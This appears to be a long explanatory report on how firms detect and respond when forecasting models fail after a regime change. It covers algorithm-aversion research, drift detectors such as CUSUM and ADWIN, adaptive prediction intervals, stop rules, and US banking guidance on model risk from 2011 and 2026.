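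The retailer's planners trusted the software more than its accuracy justified, leaving about nine in ten of its forecasts unchanged. Repeating last week's sales would have given smaller errors than either the software or the planners did.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who rejected a forecasting model that predicted better than they did. In the main version of the experiment, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

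The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies, which had final samples of 206 to 1,036 people. Participants' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked American states by airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model perform better. In the admissions experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

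*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. If this is also true at work, managers who are allowed to override a model may keep using one they would otherwise have dropped.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They measured the weight people gave to the advice as

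(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%. Every participant in an experiment received the same advice, and only its label differed:

| Task | Participants | Weight if labelled as from an algorithm | Weight if labelled as from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
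| Predicting song rankings | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |

The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result for romantic attraction. On average, the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and participants in the 2015 experiments also tended to choose the algorithm before seeing any mistakes. The experiments also differed in what participants could choose instead of the algorithm. People discount almost anyone's advice in favour of their own opinion, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who forecast regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

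People therefore seem to trust an algorithm until they see it fail, and then lose trust in it faster than they would in a person. If so, people trust a failing model longer when its errors take longer to appear. A mortgage lender that waits years to see whether borrowers default is like someone who has never seen the algorithm err. However, the algorithms in these experiments gave good advice throughout, so people were wrong to drop them. The experiments could not show how people behave when a good algorithm becomes bad.

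### AI advice that gets worse

People may not be able to tell a good AI adviser from a bad one unless they know how accurate it is. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants who knew nothing about their AI adviser's quality relied on it equally whether it was good, middling or poor. When the researchers disclosed the adviser's quality, participants relied less on the middling and poor advisers and just as much on the good one.

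Practicing a task with an AI doesn't necessarily make people better at it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes people who judged news items with an AI's help and came to depend on its verdicts. About 27% of them said they were getting better at spotting falsehoods while their measured performance declined. Planners who lose skill in this way would be less able to notice when a model starts to fail.

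*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, their estimate did not change. When estimates did change, they moved on average by nearly as much as the evidence justified. Participants were more likely to change their estimate after a more surprising result.

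Someone who gives the same estimate of an AI's accuracy after seeing a new result may still have learned from it. Suppose they put the accuracy at 80%, based on the equivalent of ten past cases. One more success should raise the estimate to (8 + 1) / 11, or about 82%, a difference that many people would round away. A failure should instead lower it to 8 / 11, or about 73%, which is harder to justify ignoring. Biswas and colleagues accept that their data can't separate rounding from real inertia.

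*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot. Each participant had five conversations, and the first four established whether the chatbot was reliable. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21%. When they did not learn the correct answers, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, so a good record brought no advantage. Trust was high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. The questions were chosen to be confusing, and people might notice bad advice sooner in work they know well.

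The closest experimental match to a regime change is a chess study that Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed. One hundred people chose moves in 30 positions, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. For one group, the AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time in the first 20 positions and 20% of the time in the last ten. The share of good final moves in this group changed as follows:

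| Positions | Good final moves |
|---|---|
| 11–20, before the change | 70% |
| 21–25, just after it | 21% |
| 26–30 | 33% |

The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no comparable drop in quality, so the positions had not simply become harder. Just after the change, people did about as well as they would have by accepting every suggestion. They then began to adapt, but only 8% of those with a high enough starting score returned to within a tenth of it by the last five positions. They had only ten positions in which to recover, so the experiment can't show whether most of them would have recovered with more.

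Trusting the AI less would not always have helped. Liu also reanalysed a study in which 244 people judged art, where misleading AI advice reduced the share of correct answers from 51% to 34%. The participants who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was right, because they rejected good advice too. In another study, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but no better at resisting wrong advice.

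### Pay, sunk costs and review

An organization can continue to act on an old forecast that nobody in it believes. Suppose a firm's planners think there is a 70% chance that demand has dropped permanently from 100 units to 70. The firm earns $40 on each unit it sells and loses $60 on each unit left over. Ordering the extra 30 units would change its expected profit by

30 × (0.3 × $40 − 0.7 × $60) = −$900

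But a sales manager who earns $10 for each unit sold and loses nothing on leftovers would expect to gain 30 × 0.3 × $10 = $90. He has a reason to defend the old forecast even if he agrees with the planners about demand. Cisco created this kind of incentive by paying its managers partly for revenue growth.

Field evidence confirms that incentives distort forecasts, though not always upwards. Fildes and colleagues cite a study of 13 large manufacturers in which many forecasters were penalized more for errors in one direction than in the other, and produced biased forecasts as a result. In a study of one multinational, 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their figures. In an American survey, 70% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, perhaps because a low forecast is easier to beat, while a British survey found no preference either way. This evidence comes mostly from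 forecasters' own accounts. Comparing similar firms with different pay schemes would better test whether paying for volume delays the response to a change.

Managers may also be reluctant to abandon a model because of sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. A firm that has spent $5 million on forecasting software should still buy a $1 million replacement if it would prevent $2 million of losses, but the manager who approved the $5 million may not want to admit that it was wasted. This motive is hard to detect in company records, because a manager who keeps a model to justify its cost behaves like one who believes in it. One test would be whether new managers replace failing models sooner than the managers who chose them do.

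The four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied also show how a forecast can go without outside review. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production met to examine the software's figures and agree on the final ones. The forecasters said that senior managers did not change these figures afterwards, so the people who made the overrides also made the final decision. An outsider could have found the weakness described above by comparing the retailer's forecasts with the previous week's sales. But all four companies used broadly similar procedures, so their records can't show how much an independent reviewer would have helped.

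People also find it awkward to review their own work, because finding a fault means admitting they missed it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment in which a human adviser overlooked a mistake in a student's course choices. Although the final schedule was correct, participants trusted the adviser less. Their trust in the AI assistant changed little. A model's builders may fear a similar loss of trust if they announce that the model has stopped working.

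### The selection objection

The main objection to learning from famous failures is that people chose to study them because they failed. A firm that ignores a run of bad forecasts is unlikely to become a case study if conditions return to normal. Massey and Wu acknowledge this problem when they introduce their experiments with two business examples. The bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its leading position. Xerox made the opposite mistake, moving resources into a new way of making computer chips that did not take over as it had expected. A collection of missed changes would leave out cases like Xerox.

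Suppose 1,000 firms see their forecasts miss badly for three months. Conditions have changed permanently for 100 of them and will return to normal for the other 900. In each group, 80% of the firms keep their model:

| | Conditions changed | Conditions return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the model | 80 | 720 |
| Replaced it | 20 | 180 |

Of the firms that kept their model, 90% were right to do so. But an investigator who studies only the largest losses will find 80 firms that ignored a warning, and may conclude that managers should act on such warnings.

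Whether keeping the model was a sensible policy depends on the costs. Suppose a needless replacement costs $1 million and keeping an outdated model costs $20 million. The 1,000 firms would then lose $2 billion in total by always keeping their models and $900 million by always replacing them. If keeping an outdated model costs $5 million instead, always keeping them is cheaper, at $500 million. The two policies cost the same when the loss from an outdated model is $9 million. Researchers can estimate that loss from case studies of failures, but not how often warnings are false alarms or how much it costs to act on them.

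This is a serious objection to any claim that managers in general trust their models too much. It is a weaker objection to explanations of how a particular loss grew, because a long lead time adds to a surplus regardless of how many other firms were lucky.

Experiments avoid the problem because researchers count every participant, including those who were right to do nothing. These experiments have found errors in both directions, but their participants were mostly students or online volunteers with little at stake. The forecasting records from the four companies are more realistic and include thousands of uneventful weeks. They also include the software's original figure for each override, so the researchers could tell what the forecast would have been without it. But the records exclude products without a continuous forecast history, which may include some whose markets changed most, and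 the detailed 2006 analysis covers only forecasts for the next week or month.

To answer the objection, researchers would need to choose a large group of firms before anyone knew which would fail. Each firm would agree in advance on a statistical method for detecting warnings, then record every warning, what managers did about it and what it cost. Firms that replaced a model would keep running the old one in the background to see whether its forecasts recovered. The study would also have to span several downturns, since a thousand firms hit by the same recession provide much less evidence than a thousand separate changes.

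Even then, the firms that kept their models might differ from those that replaced them, for instance by having better managers. A firm with many products could reduce this problem by randomly choosing, after each warning, which products stay on the old model. A retailer could do this at modest cost with goods it reorders every week, but a lender would have to risk years of bad loans to run the same test.

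## Methods for detecting a regime change

People who judge forecast errors by eye tend to overreact when conditions are stable and underreact when they are unstable. A statistical test applies the same rule to every week's error, and the firm chooses that rule before it sees the errors. The firm still has to decide how much evidence to require before acting, because requiring less leads to more false alarms.

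### Page's cumulative sum

The oldest of these tests come from factories, where engineers plot measurements on control charts. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, signals when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. (About two thirds of ordinary measurements fall within one standard deviation.) This chart catches large changes quickly, but a small lasting change can go on for months without a measurement that extreme.

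In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations instead. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* illustrates the idea with samples from a process that normally averages 50. The running total of their differences from 50 stays near zero for seven samples, then climbs from the eighth, when the average rises. Page's chart, called CUSUM for "cumulative sum", adds a threshold:

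S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here z_t is the forecast error in period t, divided by the standard deviation of errors in normal times. Subtracting k each period stops ordinary errors from piling up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of good forecasts doesn't hide a later shift. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, setting k to half the size of the shift one wants to detect gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms. The usual choice of 0.5 is therefore best for detecting shifts of one standard deviation. A higher h makes false alarms rarer.

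Suppose a firm forecasts sales of 100 units a week, and its errors normally have a standard deviation of 10 units. It counts an error as positive when sales fall short of the forecast, and it uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. In week 5, average demand falls permanently to 85 units.

| Week | Sales | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 106 | −0.6 | 0 |
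| 5 | 88 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 81 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 91 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 84 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 87 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 83 | 1.7 | 5.6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after six weeks of lower demand. The largest weekly error is 1.9 standard deviations, so a Shewhart chart would not have signaled. The cumulative sum also helps date the change. It was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that demand fell in week 5.

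The forecast in this example stays at 100. If the firm used exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2, its forecast would follow sales down and the errors would shrink. Without random variation, the sum would peak at about 2.5 and never trigger an alarm. By then the firm would be basing new orders on a better forecast, but orders already on their way would still reflect the old one. To find out whether those orders are too large, the firm would have to compare sales with the forecast it used when it placed them.

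### False alarms and delay

Statisticians judge a chart by how long it takes to signal, on average, with and without a change. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives these figures for the Shewhart chart and for CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Periods until a Shewhart signal | Periods until a CUSUM signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
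| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly. The table is for two-sided charts, which keep one sum for sales below the forecast and another for sales above it. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) derives the two-sided figures from the one-sided ones. A single sum like the one in the example gives about half as many false alarms.

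If false alarms occur an average of 465 periods apart, a single weekly series produces one about every nine years, which few managers would mind. A retailer that monitors 1,000 products weekly would get about two false alarms a week (1,000 / 465), and its staff may soon stop investigating alarms.

The retailer can reduce false alarms by raising h. With k at 0.5, each one-point increase makes them about 2.7 times rarer but delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by about two weeks. Raising h to 9.7 would cut false alarms to about one a year for all 1,000 products combined, but detection would take about 20 weeks instead of 10.

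If the same change affects many products, the retailer can detect it sooner by monitoring their average error. The average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation one tenth that of a single error. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations, which takes 139 weeks to detect in one series, is therefore 2.5 standard deviations of the average, and CUSUM detects a shift of that size in about three weeks. The gain is smaller in practice because holidays and weather affect many products at once, so their errors aren't independent. The method still suits errors like the one in Zillow's forecast of price growth, which affected every house it bought.

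All these figures apply only if the firm learns each outcome immediately. If outcomes arrive 26 weeks late, CUSUM takes about 26 + 10 = 36 weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and a better chart can shorten only the last 10. The firm keeps making commitments throughout those 36 weeks.

### The population stability index

Because lenders wait so long for outcomes, they also monitor the inputs to their models. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the mix of current applicants with the mix in the data behind the model:

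index = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i / e_i)

The lender sorts applicants into bins, for example by credit score. For each bin i, e_i is the expected share of applicants and a_i is the actual share. Suppose there are three bins:

| Credit score | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln(0.90) = 0.005 |
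| High | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.67) = 0.041 |

The index is 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable and anything above 0.25 is a major change, so this lender would look into it.

The lender's forecasts may still be accurate. Suppose the model puts the default rates in the three bins at 10%, 4% and 1%. If those rates still hold, the expected overall default rate rises from 4.3% to 5.5%, and the model will predict the increase correctly. If instead the mix stays at 20%, 50% and 30% while the default rate in every bin doubles, the overall rate rises from 4.3% to 8.6%. The model misses the whole increase, and the index is zero. This is relationship drift, which can't be detected from the inputs alone. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a debt collection model whose inputs can look stable while inflation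 or higher interest rates leave borrowers less able to pay.

The index also doesn't show the direction of a change. Subprime borrowers' average credit score rose between 2001 and 2004, so an index based on scores could have signalled a change, but it would have looked like an improvement.

A large change in a model's inputs doesn't always make its forecasts worse. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested three other measures of input change on two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. The models forecast road traffic under nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, their forecasts were at least as accurate after the shift as before. In one dataset, the shift to weekends had the lowest severity score but raised errors by up to 29%. Both models rescale recent data by its average and spread before they forecast. If traffic halves but keeps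 its usual pattern, the measures show a large change even though the model receives almost the same input as before. Weekends are predictable, so these were not regime changes, but the same rescaling would make the measures misleading after a lasting change in level.

### Early proxies

A firm can often observe early signs of an outcome before the final result is known. A borrower who defaults within two years has usually missed a payment long before that, and a house that will sell at a loss may first sit on the market for weeks. These early proxies can reveal relationship drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, because they depend on what customers do after the forecast.

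A proxy is a weaker signal than the outcome itself, so it has to be early enough to make up for that. The figures for CUSUM show the tradeoff. Suppose a change shifts the final outcome by one standard deviation, and the firm can choose among three indicators:

| Indicator | Weeks until known | Shift, in standard deviations | Weeks for CUSUM to detect it | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 26 | 1.0 | 10 | 36 weeks |
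| Good proxy | 2 | 0.75 | 17 | 19 weeks |
| Weak proxy | 2 | 0.5 | 38 | 40 weeks |

The good proxy cuts the delay in detecting a change almost in half, but detecting it with the weak proxy takes longer than waiting for the outcome, even though each proxy reading arrives 24 weeks earlier.

For a company that buys and resells houses, time to sell is a natural proxy, and the company can track it by the share of houses sold within 30 days of listing. The average time for houses sold so far is misleadingly short at first because only the fastest sales have happened. If 60 out of 100 houses usually sell within 30 days and only 40 do this month, the shortfall is about four standard deviations, provided the sales are independent. The company would know this a month after listing the houses, while many of them were still unsold.

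Cancellations are a good proxy for a manufacturer to track because they show how many orders turn into sales. But during a shortage they come late, because customers don't cancel their duplicate orders until the first one arrives, and by then the manufacturer has already bought the parts. Cisco's falling inventory turns and the parts piling up at its contract manufacturers were earlier indicators.

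Proxies can also become less reliable. Missed payments, for example, were a weaker sign of default during the payment holidays of 2020. Monitoring several proxies with different causes reduces this risk, though each one adds false alarms.

### A detector with an adaptive window

To use CUSUM, someone has to specify what normal errors look like. A newer approach compares errors in a recent window with older ones, but someone then has to choose how far back the window goes. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts the window automatically.

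ADWIN keeps a list of recent results, for instance 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. Whenever a new result arrives, it considers different ways to split the list into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly allow, it signals a change and discards the older results. The simplest version of the test allows a gap of

√( ln(4n / δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

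The older part has n₀ results, the newer part has n₁, and n is the total. A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer, and a typical value is 0.002.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and drops the older ones when their error rate differs from that of the newer ones by more than an allowed gap. Suppose a grocery service's predictions about what is in stock were wrong for 10% of the last 800 items, and panic buying raises the error rate to 30%. After 100 new results, the allowed gap is 28 percentage points, so ADWIN keeps all the results because the difference is only 20 points. After 300, the allowed gap is 18 points, so ADWIN drops the older results. The remaining results all come from the new conditions, so engineers can retrain the model on data from the same period. While conditions are stable, the window keeps growing and the estimate of the error rate becomes more precise.

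A service that checks thousands of items an hour collects 300 results almost immediately. A lender that makes 25 loans a month would need a year, plus the time it takes to find out which borrowers defaulted.

### Tests of drift detectors

Detectors are hard to test on real data because nobody knows exactly when conditions changed. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) addressed this by shuffling seven real datasets to remove any existing changes and then inserting artificial ones at random points. They tested 14 detectors, with 50 trials for each dataset and type of change.

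The detector ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs. When the researchers scrambled the order of the input columns, it scored 0.98 on a 0-to-1 scale that rewards catching changes and penalizes false alarms. When they left the inputs alone and changed the correct answers for one class of cases (relationship drift), it scored zero. SEED, which monitors prediction errors, had the best average rank on relationship drift but an average detection rate of only 58%.

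Another detector, GMA, caught nearly every change of every kind, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. Most detectors had more trouble with gradual changes. When the correct answers changed, ADWIN detected 47% of sudden changes and 27% of gradual ones. These results are optimistic for most businesses because the detectors received each outcome immediately.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM, which tracks how often a model is wrong, and Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, were slower but gave fewer false alarms.

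Page-Hinkley's results differed between the two benchmarks. It was one of the worst detectors in Cerqueira and colleagues' tests, even after tuning, but had competitive overall scores with its default settings in Iovine and colleagues' tests. The two benchmarks used different data and scoring rules. They also showed how much a detector's performance depends on the model it monitors. On one data stream, DDM went an average of 238,456 predictions between false alarms when monitoring one simple model, and 1,408 when monitoring another.

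A firm therefore can't pick a detector from a published ranking with much confidence. It can instead apply Cerqueira and colleagues' method to its own records, inserting changes large enough to cost it money and counting how many each detector catches. During the test, it should withhold each outcome from the detectors for as long as that outcome would take to arrive in practice.

### Prediction intervals that widen

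A forecasting system can widen the range it reports around each forecast instead of giving an alarm. Conformal inference, in its basic form, sets this range from past errors. If 90% of past errors were smaller than 12 units, a range of 12 units either side of the forecast should contain the outcome about 90% of the time, as long as new errors resemble old ones. After a regime change, outcomes fall outside the range much more often.

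Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the range respond to its own misses. After each outcome, their method updates the miss rate it aims for:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The long-run target miss rate α might be 10%. The current aim is α_t, and err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the method reacts. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the aim by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5. Two misses in a row lower it from 10% to 1%, so the next range must contain 99% of past errors. A third miss takes the aim below zero, and the range becomes infinite. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, going from 10% to 1% takes 20 misses in a row.

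"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proves that the miss rate approaches the target in the long run, however the data change. If the method starts at a target of 10%, the overall miss rate after T periods differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ) / (γT), where γ controls how much the method adjusts after each period. After 1,000 periods (19 years of weekly forecasts), this limit is about 2 percentage points for γ = 0.05 but 18 points for γ = 0.005. The method can also meet this guarantee while missing many times in a row just after a change, when misses may do the most harm, if it misses rarely enough at other times.

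Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive prediction ranges on the size of daily swings in share prices, including Fannie Mae's. In 2008, ranges with a fixed target failed badly, while the adaptive ranges still contained the actual value close to 90% of the time. But each of these rates was an average over 500 trading days, which is too long to show how well the adaptive ranges worked in the first weeks of the crisis.

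El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, simulated sudden shifts in forecast errors with outcomes delayed by up to 40 periods. Longer delays generally led to more misses after a shift, and coverage usually took more than 100 periods to recover. After a shift of two standard deviations, it took 101 periods with a delay of one period and 158 with a delay of five. Recovery times were long partly because they averaged coverage over the latest 100 periods. Keeping only the last 100 errors instead of 250 usually sped up recovery when the average error had shifted, but usually slowed it when the errors had become more variable.

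The method can also overcorrect. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that several more predictions may go out before anyone sees the effect of an adjustment. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proposes a method that adapts faster by recalculating past errors as if the current model had made the earlier forecasts. In one simulation with a target of 90%, its intervals covered 90.5% of outcomes and had an average width of 2.9. Intervals from four standard versions covered 91% to 96% but were wider, at 3.9 to 6.3.

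A wider forecast range prevents losses only if the decision rule uses it. A company that buys houses and bases its offers on the central forecast will pay the same whether the range is 2% or 10% either side.

### Cutting commitments after an alarm

The probability that an alarm is real depends on both the detector and how often conditions change. The retailer with 1,000 products gets about 2.2 false alarms a week. If demand for each product changes permanently once every five years, the retailer also gets about 3.8 real alarms a week, so 64% of all alarms are real. If demand changes only once every 20 years, 31% are real.

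Suppose one alarm suggests that weekly demand has dropped from 100 units to 85. Each leftover unit costs the firm $60, and each missed sale costs $40. If p is the probability that the drop is real, ordering 100 units has an expected cost of p × 15 × $60, and ordering 85 has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 15 × $40. The smaller order has the lower expected cost when p is above 40%. The firm should cut its order if demand changes every five years, because p is then above 40%, but not if demand changes every 20 years, because p is then lower.

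A business with thin margins should cut back on weaker evidence. The house buyer in the earlier example expected to earn $4,000 per house if its forecast was right and to lose $22,600 if prices came in 7% lower. If those are the only two possibilities, buying is unprofitable once the chance of the lower price exceeds

$4,000 / ($4,000 + $22,600) ≈ 15%

A firm can place smaller orders, make lower offers and sign shorter contracts without a new model, and it can reverse these changes the following week if the alarm was false, but they don't help with what it has already bought.

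### Retraining or switching models

Retraining a model on recent data, the usual response to an alarm, helps little if most of those data come from before the change. When the alarm sounded in week 10 of the CUSUM example, the firm had six weeks of sales at the new level. If its forecast is the average of the last two years, updating it gives about 99 units. The average of the last six weeks is about 86, close to the true figure of 85. Six observations are enough to estimate an average but too few to refit a model with dozens of weights.

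A simpler model needs fewer observations. In its main tests, *SynForecast* compared simple classical methods with two small machine learning models across ten combinations of data type and history length. The classical methods had the lowest error in nine of them, though this may not hold against larger machine learning models.

Large pretrained models, which need no retraining, might be a good replacement too, but researchers disagree about how well they cope with a break. Their weights stay fixed, but they also take the latest data as input and can adjust to a new level that appears in it. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) argues that they can't adapt to a regime missing from their training data, which is too strong as a general claim.

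*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, on 7,200 simulated series of nine kinds. In one kind, the level jumped by ten times the usual noise about 70% of the way through the history. On forecasts 12 steps ahead, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for every kind and length of series, including those with a jump. Every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times that of the best method for some kind and length of series, though the worst of these results came from short seasonal histories rather than jumps. Four other pretrained models were less consistent than TimesFM-3, but it lost this advantage on longer forecasts. Because the jumps were large and already in the history, the test shows how well a model adjusts to an obvious break.

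Real breaks don't necessarily favour pretrained models. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared them with a standard statistical method on 50 financial assets before and after 1 March 2020. With one exception, models that did worse than the standard method overall also did worse in each period. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) measured how much data classical methods need to catch up with pretrained models. The pretrained models stayed ahead on 16 of 30 datasets. The classical methods won with 5% of the data or less on six, and needed at least 20% on the other eight. This suggests that a pretrained model is often a reasonable stopgap while data from the new regime are scarce, although the study did not test breaks.

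*Position* (2026) proposes judging models by how many data points they need after a break to return to their earlier error. This measure is more useful to a planner than average accuracy in calm periods. But if the new conditions are less predictable than the old ones, even a perfect model may never return to its earlier error, so comparing models with the best method available after the break would be fairer.

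A firm can also keep several models and switch between them. In Bishi and colleagues' study, weekend traffic raised forecast errors, and the researchers tried but failed to adapt a model to the new inputs without waiting for outcomes. Choosing between two pretrained models according to the time of the forecast worked better, with an average error of 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.8 and 26.1 when each model was used alone. The researchers could learn from earlier weekends which model to use when, but a firm has no such record after an unprecedented change.

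### Stopping

Stopping is the safest response to a real alarm, but usually the most expensive response to a false one. A stop rule is a limit, fixed in advance, at which a system loses some or all of its authority to act. It spares managers from arguing about the evidence while sales targets are at stake, and it works best if it doesn't depend on the forecast in question. For example, a company that buys and resells houses could stop making offers whenever its unsold stock exceeds four months of sales. Zillow would have exceeded that limit by a wide margin at the end of September 2021, since it had added more than twice as many houses in three months as it had sold.

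The firm should also decide in advance how it will start again. A firm that stops buying houses can still test its forecasts against other people's sales. But a lender that stops lending altogether gets no evidence about new loans, so it can't tell when its model has become reliable again. It could keep getting that evidence by making a few loans, with a fixed limit on its total losses.

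## Rules and practice for monitoring deployed models, 2011 to 2026

Most firms can choose how to monitor their forecasts, but American banks have regulators who issue guidance on it. In April 2011, after the mortgage losses of 2008, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and explicitly non-binding, and does not cover the newest kinds of AI.

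### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the potential for harm "from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs and reports". A model can therefore be risky even if its calculations are right. For example, a bank misuses a model if it keeps using it after markets or customers have changed, even if the bank hasn't noticed the change. Under this definition, the bank is responsible for dealing with such changes, including those the model's builders could not have foreseen.

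The regulators' main remedy was "effective challenge", critical review by informed people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. Reviewers need the right incentives, enough technical skill, and the influence to make others act. The regulators warned against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because people seldom question a result that benefits them.

Under SR 11-7, regulators expected a bank to keep checking a model's data and code once it was in use, compare its output with that of other models, and track overrides. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve its results, the model probably needs rebuilding. SR 11-7 did not apply to Zillow, but under a similar policy, an overlay on every offer would have been a reason to investigate the pricing model.

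Banks also had to set ranges of acceptable error in advance and compare forecasts with outcomes. The regulators distinguished between testing how well a model ranks borrowers and testing how accurately it predicts the level of losses. For forecasts that take years to check, they recommended adding "early warning" measures that start soon after the model's launch. They also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year.

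The Federal Reserve and OCC described the problem that Rajan and colleagues had found in subprime lending. They wrote that if a credit model does not reflect changes in how a bank approves loans, the bank could make costly decisions before the model's performance visibly worsens. But they let each bank decide how large an error was acceptable. A bank that followed every step could still detect the problem late, because an annual review can't include defaults that have not happened yet.

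### The April 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), differs from the 2011 version in several ways:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with simpler steps for small ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any method that uses theory or statistics to turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex methods of this kind |
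| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Overrides | Track them and treat frequent ones as a warning | Overlays are a possible response to a failing model |
| Early-warning measures | Recommended for long forecasts | Not mentioned |
| Compliance | Banks should confirm that they conform | No criticism for failing to comply |

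Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. The guidance still covers other machine learning. For example, it applies to a neural network that predicts defaults, but may not apply to a system that reads a loan application and writes a recommendation.

The new guidance keeps many of the old principles, including effective challenge, comparison with outcomes, and monitoring for changes in products, clients and markets. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices". Smaller banks may need to follow the guidance too if they rely heavily on complex models.

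### Arguments about the change

The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many people considered the 2011 guidance too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, says that the old guidance was meant to prevent the use of bad models, while under the new guidance, not using models also counts as a risk. It defends the exclusion of AI by arguing that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework.

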